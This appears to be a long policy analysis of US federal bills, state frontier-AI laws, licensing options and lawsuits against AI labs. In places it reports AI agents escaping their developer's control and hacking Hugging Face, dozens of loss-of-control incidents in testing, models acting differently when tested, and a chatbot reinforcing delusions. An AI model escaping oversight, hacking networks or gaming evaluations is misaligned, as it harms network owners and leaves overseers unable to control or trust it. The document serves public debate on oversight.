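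Even if all data centre construction stopped, the labs would still have a lot of computing power. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. A halt would limit further growth, which could slow the frontier considerably if the halt were nationwide and lasted for years. Labs would look for sites abroad, where American export rules would still apply to the chips.

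It is harder to predict what a lab would cut if it ran short of computing power. OpenAI uses the same computers for research and for serving about a billion people, so it could free up capacity to train its next model by raising prices or tightening usage limits. Loudoun's pause may affect training even less, because the county's main attraction is fast connections to customers and other networks. Training runs don't need those connections, which is one reason labs have built their largest clusters in places like Indiana and Tennessee.

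A zoning board that refuses a data center blocks a hospital's computing along with a frontier lab's, and the refusal has no effect on which safeguards the lab puts in its models. If the board approves the data center, it normally has no say over what happens inside. These powers are therefore a blunt way to affect the pace of development. To influence its direction, officials would have to attach conditions about the models to something the developer wants.

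Federal land is probably the best opportunity for such oversight, because the government can set terms in the lease. In January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer sites for very large AI data centres. His order also called for evaluations of the national security implications of models developed there. Trump revoked it in July 2025 and replaced it with an order meant to speed up permits, which kept the offer of federal land but left out the model evaluations. The Energy Department then offered land at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

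## What would new federal law add?

Officials have had to rely on powers that Congress wrote for exports, wartime production and suspect suppliers to influence AI developers. Several bills would give them powers designed for AI. The mildest would only let officials see more of what developers do. Stronger ones would let them make a company fix a problem, stop a model in an emergency, require permission in advance, or ban some systems. None had become law by early December 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

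### Bills that mainly gather information

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal that would have the defence secretary write reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Because the proposal works through contracts, it would not cover developers that don't sell to the Pentagon. For now, that would presumably include Anthropic, which the Pentagon has shut out.

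Another bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Biden set up a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, by executive order, but the Homeland Security Department dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese hack of American phone companies. A board created by Congress would be harder to dissolve.

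Bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would establish an AI Risk Board and define a frontier model by its capabilities. The definition covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It would cover a dangerous model however little computing power went into it, but the clause about modification might extend it to almost any capable model.

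### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes closest to a complete system of oversight. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They took it from a seven-week-old, 269-page discussion draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

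The bill has moved more slowly since. The House sent it to its energy and science committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No committee vote appears to have taken place. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

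The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still the one before the committees. It sorts developers into three tiers based on revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
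| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report every three months on risks from using its own models |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously |

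Companies in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower tiers. OpenAI is far above the top threshold because it spent about $27 billion on research and development in 2024 and 2025 alone. A start-up that rented enough chips for one large training run would have only the duties in the first row.

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

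The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write and follow a framework that sets out the danger levels they test for, how they protect their weights, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter in which a coalition asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The Act would do this only in part, because each company would choose its own thresholds, with as much freedom as regulations that nobody has written yet allow.

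The bill would leave two gaps in what officials see. Biden required developers to report training plans in advance, but the bill would not, so the government might not learn of a model until its developer was already using it. The second gap is the 10^26 threshold, which the under secretary could raise but not lower. A developer that stayed below it, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, would be exempt from every duty in the bill and from the emergency powers, however dangerous its model.

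### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

The top tier's verifiers would be private organisations licensed by the government. They would have access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the government at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it was responding, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

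This is a clever answer to the government's shortage of experts, since verifiers could use the labs' money to pay salaries that CAISI can't. The main weakness is that verifiers would depend on the labs they check for income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. A verifier might have only half a dozen possible customers, so losing one would significantly reduce its income.

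The bill tries to deal with this by having the under secretary write conflict-of-interest rules and normally requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Congress's audit office would report each year on how independent the market was. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. To win, a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Perhaps nobody would take the work without some protection, but this immunity would leave the possible loss of a licence as verifiers' main legal reason to be careful.

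It is also unclear what would happen if a developer rejected a verifier's advice. The bill fines a company that denies access, misses a report or misleads the government, but its list of violations doesn't clearly include refusing to fix a problem the verifier identified. The verifier could recommend corrections and report, but couldn't compel a developer to act unless the under secretary wrote rules on when a correction is mandatory or put the same demands into the minimum requirements for frameworks, which do carry fines.

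Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator without power to block a release can bind a company only as far as the evaluator's capacity allows. CAISI's record fits this argument. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in 2025, because the office had the skill to spot them and they were easy to fix. Skill alone would achieve less if a fix meant delaying a launch for three months. The verifiers might well have more skill than CAISI, and the bill's emergency orders could block a release, though only in extreme cases.

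The first report from a verifier could arrive two years after the bill became law, even if the government licensed a verifier on the day it finished the rules. The government would have 180 days to write the rules, very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier would then have up to six months to report.

### An office in one line

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates its regulator in a single line of the definitions. The under secretary, appointed by the commerce secretary, would have to write three sets of rules in six months, license the verifiers and review every incident report. The bill authorises no money or staff for this, and the fees it lets the office charge large developers can only cover the cost of the registry. CAISI has too little money for its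 existing work.

Critics also noticed that the sponsors had dropped their earlier protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that employees could report what they saw, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, since anyone could send the under secretary a confidential report about a serious incident. The lack of protection matters because officials would depend heavily on what companies choose to write down.

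Supporters of the FRONTIER Act include the consumer group Public Knowledge, which called it the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI, called the bill the strongest safety proposal to date but still asked for changes. Much of the remaining opposition concerns a section that would override state laws on the same subjects.

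### Forty-five days, then ninety

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the model's release, the developer's internal use of it, or its development, so officials would have clear authority to stop a training run. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer disobey, which might include a cloud provider.

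An order that ran its full course would go like this:

- On day 0, a provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The secretary normally has to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
- By day 3, Congress gets a copy and the reasons.
- By day 10, the developer must decide whether to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule.
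- On day 45, the provisional order lapses, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one that sets out the facts and reasons in writing.
- On day 135, a final order issued on day 45 lapses. The secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, as often as he likes, but has to make a new finding each time.

A hearing can shorten the first stage, because the provisional order ends a week after the ruling. The secretary could choose the hearing officer and would have to show "adequate evidence", which is not a demanding standard.

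Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review only a final order, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal district court in Washington would hear the case first and could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and Legion, a customer, sued on the eleventh day. Under the Act, nobody could have brought an ordinary challenge during those 18 days, so companies would be no better off in this respect.

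Developers would be much better off in other respects. Unlike Lutnick's open-ended letter, an emergency order would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for ending it, and identify any fix that would remove the risk. The secretary would have to withdraw the order once those conditions were met. Anthropic could also have argued that the standard wasn't met, since by its account the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws, far short of a billion dollars in damage. Lutnick might have found it hard to write a finding that survived review.

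Unlike most of the bill, the emergency power would take effect without a waiting period. For up to two years, the secretary could therefore stop a model without a verifier's report, using information not much better than officials had in June.

### How the bill could bind the president

Trahan has called the federal government's present approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). To end this approach, a subsection of her bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on those grounds would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to have a court declare it so.

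A president could no longer use export law, the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers for this purpose, unless Congress amended them to refer to the FRONTIER Act. A president who tried anyway would be acting against Congress's will, as Truman did in the steel seizure case. The president could still claim a constitutional responsibility for national defence, but a similar argument failed for Truman during the Korean War.

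The harder problem is that the clause depends on why officials acted. Lutnick's June letter was about the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future secretary could write the same letter, insist that the concern was spying, not an imminent catastrophe, and use export law as before. The clause also covers actions based only "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, which would help a company that sued, but the company would still need evidence of what officials were thinking.

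The government would have to give reasons, notify Congress and face a deadline when it acted on the gravest dangers, but it could keep sending private letters about lesser ones. An administration that wanted to avoid those requirements would therefore have an incentive to understate the danger.

The clause would probably do little about informal pressure either. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, they issued no order, so a court would have had nothing to declare unenforceable. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic would also survive, because it rests on the risk to military systems. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office still lists the clause among the bill's main features. It belongs there, because no other pending proposal described here does as much to put power over AI releases under published law instead of the president's discretion.

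### Other ways to stop or ban a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order developers to do so, with milder steps for milder incidents. Lieu's office complained that Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

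The duty to keep an off switch would add little for models on a company's own servers, as the Fable shutdown showed. It would matter more for software agents that had spread to other people's computers.

One of the two July bills would give the emergency power to Commerce, and the other would give it to Homeland Security. If Congress passed both as written, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce could act on an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts would have to decide which department had the authority during an emergency, unless Congress had already settled the question with a cross-reference.

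The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced system. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has supercomputers and scientists who are used to secret work. Developers would not need a good test result to release a system, so the bill falls somewhere between compulsory testing and a licence.

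Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human abilities across the board and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that this would criminalise AI that already exists. Developers need to be able to recognise a banned system before they build it, and there is no agreed test for superintelligence. Banning precursor traits is an attempt to draw the line early, but an earlier line covers more ordinary products.

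| Proposal | What it would let officials do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill on defence AI contractors | See | Proposed in October, not passed |
| Cyber and AI review board | See | Proposed in November, not passed |
| Warner's AI Risk Board | See | Text dates from July, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | See, correct, stop | In House committees; sponsor has promised revised text |
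| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | See; block developers that refuse testing | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | See, stop | Introduced in July, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet in bill form | Outline released on November 19 |
| Cantwell's principles | Not yet in bill form | Principles only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban | Introduced in September, not passed |

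Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, announced their SAFE AI Act in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle much of any AI law. An outline or a set of principles can shape negotiations, but companies can't yet tell from it what they would have to do.

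### What a daily fine is worth

According to The Next Web, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's fines are per violation, and each day counts separately.

| Maximum fine per day | For what | Share of OpenAI's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Failing to register | 0.01% |
| $1 million | Breaking the rules on frameworks, reports or verifiers | 0.9% |
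| $10 million | Disobeying an emergency order | 9% |
| $20 million | Disobeying in two ways at once | 18% |

Even a fine of $10 million a day might not be enough alone. If the forbidden model brought in more than 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue, the company would earn more by keeping it on sale and paying the fine. At $20 million a day, the threshold would be 18 percent, which a flagship model might well exceed. Defying a 45-day order would cost OpenAI up to $450 million at the lower rate, but the company was already losing about $118 million a day that quarter, so its investors are used to large losses in the hope of larger returns later.

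A flat fine is much harder on small companies. A developer that barely qualified as large, with $50 million in revenue over three years, would earn about $46,000 a day, so a $1 million fine would be about 22 times its daily revenue. The European Union's AI Act partly avoids this by allowing fines of up to 3 percent of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, which equals 120 days of the FRONTIER Act's highest fine.

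But the bill's main threats are prison and court orders rather than fines. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could be imprisoned for up to ten years, and a judge would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation. Few executives would risk that for a week's sales. The $1 million fines carry no criminal penalty, and they would affect a lab of OpenAI's size mostly through embarrassment and any accompanying court orders.

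### Should developers need a licence?

The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register before building a frontier model, but the government would have no grounds to refuse a company that filled in the form truthfully and paid the fee. A licensing requirement would go further, making the developer satisfy a regulator before each release, or perhaps before each large training run.

The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer release it unless the commerce secretary could show an imminent catastrophe. A licensing law would block the release until the developer had shown that the model was safe enough. The choice therefore depends a great deal on whether releasing a dangerous model seems worse than delaying a safe one.

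The classic argument for making producers wait for approval comes from medicine. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. By the time the company withdrew its application, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Kelsey had no proof of harm when she began asking, so under a law like the FRONTIER Act, which puts the burden of proof on the government, the drug would have gone on sale.

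A regulator that can refuse approval also gets better information from companies. Aircraft makers share their test data with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because they can't sell a new airliner without its certificate. The FAA publishes its requirements in advance, including how much load a wing must bear, so a manufacturer knows what it has to prove and can object if officials ask for something else. Frontier developers already wait for the government's approval in practice, but they have none of those protections. The best argument for a licence today seems to be that it would put rules around a power officials already use.

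One argument against licensing is that no test can yet show that a frontier model is safe, whereas the FAA can rely on established engineering tests for aircraft and the FDA on randomised trials for drugs. Models also sometimes behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. Without a reliable test, a licensing office would have to rely on its own judgement or the developer's.

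The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would start with a much wider knowledge gap than the FAA had. Capture weakened the FAA's original decision to certify the plane, but its licensing power still let it ground the plane in the United States for 20 months, until Boeing had changed it.

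Nuclear power is the usual cautionary example of regulatory delay. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished certifying it in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed another review. AI models are replaced much faster than reactors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released two successors by the end of November. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in ten months. If American models had to wait that long and Chinese ones didn't, the 93-day American lead in publicly available models would become a lag of about seven months, even if research inside the labs never slowed.

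Reviews can be faster. The FDA authorised Pfizer's Covid vaccine three weeks after the company applied, because its staff had prepared for months and had agreed beforehand on what evidence they wanted. It could do this because it already had thousands of experienced scientists. An AI licensing office could probably review each model in 30 days if Congress paid for a similar level of preparation. With CAISI's present budget, it would either approve models without understanding them or delay their release.

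A licence would also favour companies that could afford lawyers and withstand the delay. This concern is serious for a general licence but weaker for a narrow one. Anyone who can spend a billion dollars on AI development can pay for an application, and a law could exempt everyone else, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers mostly do. Established labs might still influence the standards so that only their own methods were acceptable.

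Where Congress put the office would matter too. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Congress split the agency because the two jobs conflicted. The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill recorded in ETO AGORA, would likewise have put a Commerce under secretary in charge of a new AI Safety Review Office.

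The power to refuse licences would also let the government favour some labs over others. A president who wanted to punish a lab could do more damage by withholding a licence than by cancelling a contract, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. Written criteria and quick access to a court would help, but less so if judges deferred to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in September.

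A general licence looks premature while the government has neither a reliable test nor the staff to apply one. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It would require testing only for the few most capable models and let the developer go ahead after a fixed deadline unless officials refused and gave their reasons in writing. The FRONTIER Act includes the power to stop a model and the requirement for written reasons, but it does not require a government test before release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would.

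## What can states, courts and consumer agencies do?

While Congress debates, three states have passed frontier safety laws, and state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under much older laws. States have authority over the labs partly because of where the companies are based. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a short drive south. States can also act against companies based elsewhere. Iowa's attorney general, for example, can generally sue any company that does business with Iowans. Every state also has a general law against deceiving consumers, which applies to chatbots even if it doesn't mention AI.

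California has extra leverage over OpenAI because a nonprofit foundation controls the company, and attorneys general supervise charities. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with it. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico, the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, negotiated similar terms, and its attorney general said the committee could halt a release. OpenAI's own foundation holds that power, however, and a state could step in only by showing that OpenAI had broken the agreement.

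### Three laws from one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold and impose the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only a few companies may currently meet both tests, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. A start-up with billions in funding but no revenue would be exempt from most of the duties, however capable its model.

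A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The table draws on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and on summaries by the law firms Wilson Sonsini and Latham & Watkins (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

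| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
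| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only California's law, SB 53, is in force in early December 2026, and no enforcement action under it appears to be public. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in that case and that its wording was ambiguous.

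That dispute shows that the laws turn a company's published promises into legal duties. But the company chooses what to promise, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. The law firm WilmerHale tells AI companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under SB 53. That uncertainty may help explain why Bonta sued under consumer law.

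The fines are small for a company the size of OpenAI, which took in $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter, but they could add up if a court counted many violations. Only the state can bring a case, because Illinois's law gives private citizens no right to sue (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

So far these laws have mainly made existing practice compulsory, because the leading labs were already publishing safety frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which suggests the company didn't expect it to be much of a burden. Crowell & Moring thinks the three states have "effectively created a national compliance standard". That is plausible, since a lab is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state.

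The audits are the main new burden. Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). If an auditor found that a lab had ignored its own framework, the attorney general could act on that finding. Until the audits begin, officials depend on whistleblowers, incident reports and their own investigations.

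### Can Washington override the states?

The Trump administration wants one national rule, but Congress has not passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general signed a letter opposing another attempt at a ban. The California Attorney General's list of signatories includes several from Republican states, such as Idaho, Louisiana and South Carolina.

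On December 11, 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that the department considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

The executive order cannot cancel a state law because it only instructs federal officials. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute or regulation overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal rule or with the Constitution.

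Without a federal frontier AI statute, there is little federal law for the state laws to conflict with. The order's main constitutional theory is that states are improperly regulating interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that theory in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. California has a much closer connection to an AI lab in San Francisco than it had to those farms.

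There is no public sign that the task force has sued over any of the three frontier laws. The threat of a lawsuit might still discourage a state from passing a new law, but the governors of New York and Illinois both signed theirs after Trump issued the order.

Companies can challenge state laws too. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law that makes developers disclose what data they train on, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). SB 53 is harder to challenge on that ground because it lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

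Congress could settle the matter by passing a federal law that sets either a minimum, which states could add stricter rules to, or a ceiling, which they couldn't exceed. The June discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents. If that deadline were a minimum standard, a lab would still have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours, but if it were a ceiling, the lab could take 15 days everywhere.

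The June draft proposed a three-year ceiling on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use models. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that these two kinds of law are hard to separate, because a law about chatbots might require a developer to change how it trains or tests the model before release.

Developers have a fair argument for a ceiling, since complying with fifty different safety regimes would be expensive and wouldn't improve safety proportionately. But a ceiling depends on a federal office that can enforce the rule beneath it, and CAISI can't currently replace three states. The draft's ceiling would also have stopped Illinois from trying out audits. The draft spared laws that apply to every business, so the attorneys general could have kept suing under those.

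### Suing after the harm

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Eight more followed on October 14, each in its own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (the other seven are West Virginia, Nebraska, Montana, Kansas, Iowa, Idaho and Arkansas), according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants industry-wide rules. The suits also cover the company's rogue agents (Campbell, 2026, *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*).

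| Action | What it seeks | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits, court orders | Mostly how ChatGPT treats its users |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards | Mostly how ChatGPT treats its users |
| California against OpenAI | $2,500 per violation, restitution, surrender of profits, court orders | How OpenAI trains and tests models |
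| Four nonprofits against five labs | An order to stop developing or deploying new models | Whether the labs train new models at all |
| Private injury suits | Mainly damages | Product design and warnings |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony so far | Safety claims, and possibly model design |

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes the remedies Florida seeks, and Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) describes those sought by the eight states. An order to protect teenagers might lead OpenAI to retrain a model to handle talk of suicide differently, but the company could often comply more cheaply with filters, age checks and parental controls, which don't change the underlying model.

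The money could still matter. Newsroom America reports that states won $942 million from Meta with similar consumer claims. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), cites a $16.7 billion settlement and raises the possibility of bankruptcy for OpenAI. The two figures may refer to different cases. The smaller sum equals about nine days of OpenAI's recent revenue, and the larger about five months.

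#### California goes after the training process

California Attorney General Bonta's suit of November 16 is the most ambitious of the state cases because it concerns what OpenAI does before it has a product. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards from models while training and experimenting on them, and that, in the weeks before the break-in, it missed signs that its agents had escaped.

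The suit relies on two old legal ideas. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were misleading. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as clean air or, in this case, reasonably safe computer networks. A court that finds a nuisance can order the company to end it, which could mean stricter isolation, human monitoring or outside inspection of training runs.

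Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court held in 2017 that three companies must help pay to deal with lead paint they had promoted decades earlier. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to opioid sales. California is therefore a relatively good place to bring a nuisance claim, although nobody has yet won one against an AI lab.

The civil penalties depend heavily on how the judge counts violations. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the judge counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the judge counted every misleading statement that reached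 a customer, the total could be hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2022, a California court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson that was based on a similar count.

Bonta's office obtained a useful result, the figure of 80 incidents, before any judge had ruled. But he says OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). A lawsuit strengthens his position, since a judge can order the company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

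In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI announced more isolated testing and extra monitoring in August, before Bonta sued, so the suit didn't prompt those measures. A court order could, however, stop OpenAI from quietly dropping them later.

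#### Asking a judge to stop the frontier

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, from developing or deploying new models. This is a far more drastic remedy than any attorney general has requested. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

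A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The advocacy groups suing the labs say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the labs' models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That may be enough, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. But the groups would still have to convince a trial judge that building frontier models is an unfair business practice, and that she should order a halt to the industry that Congress has chosen not to impose. An order that broad seems very unlikely. The groups could more realistically obtain internal documents, if the case survives long enough for them to demand them.

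#### Injured users and the FTC

Dozens of private suits against OpenAI are also under way. Families and users typically argue that a chatbot was a defective product or that its maker failed to warn them. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

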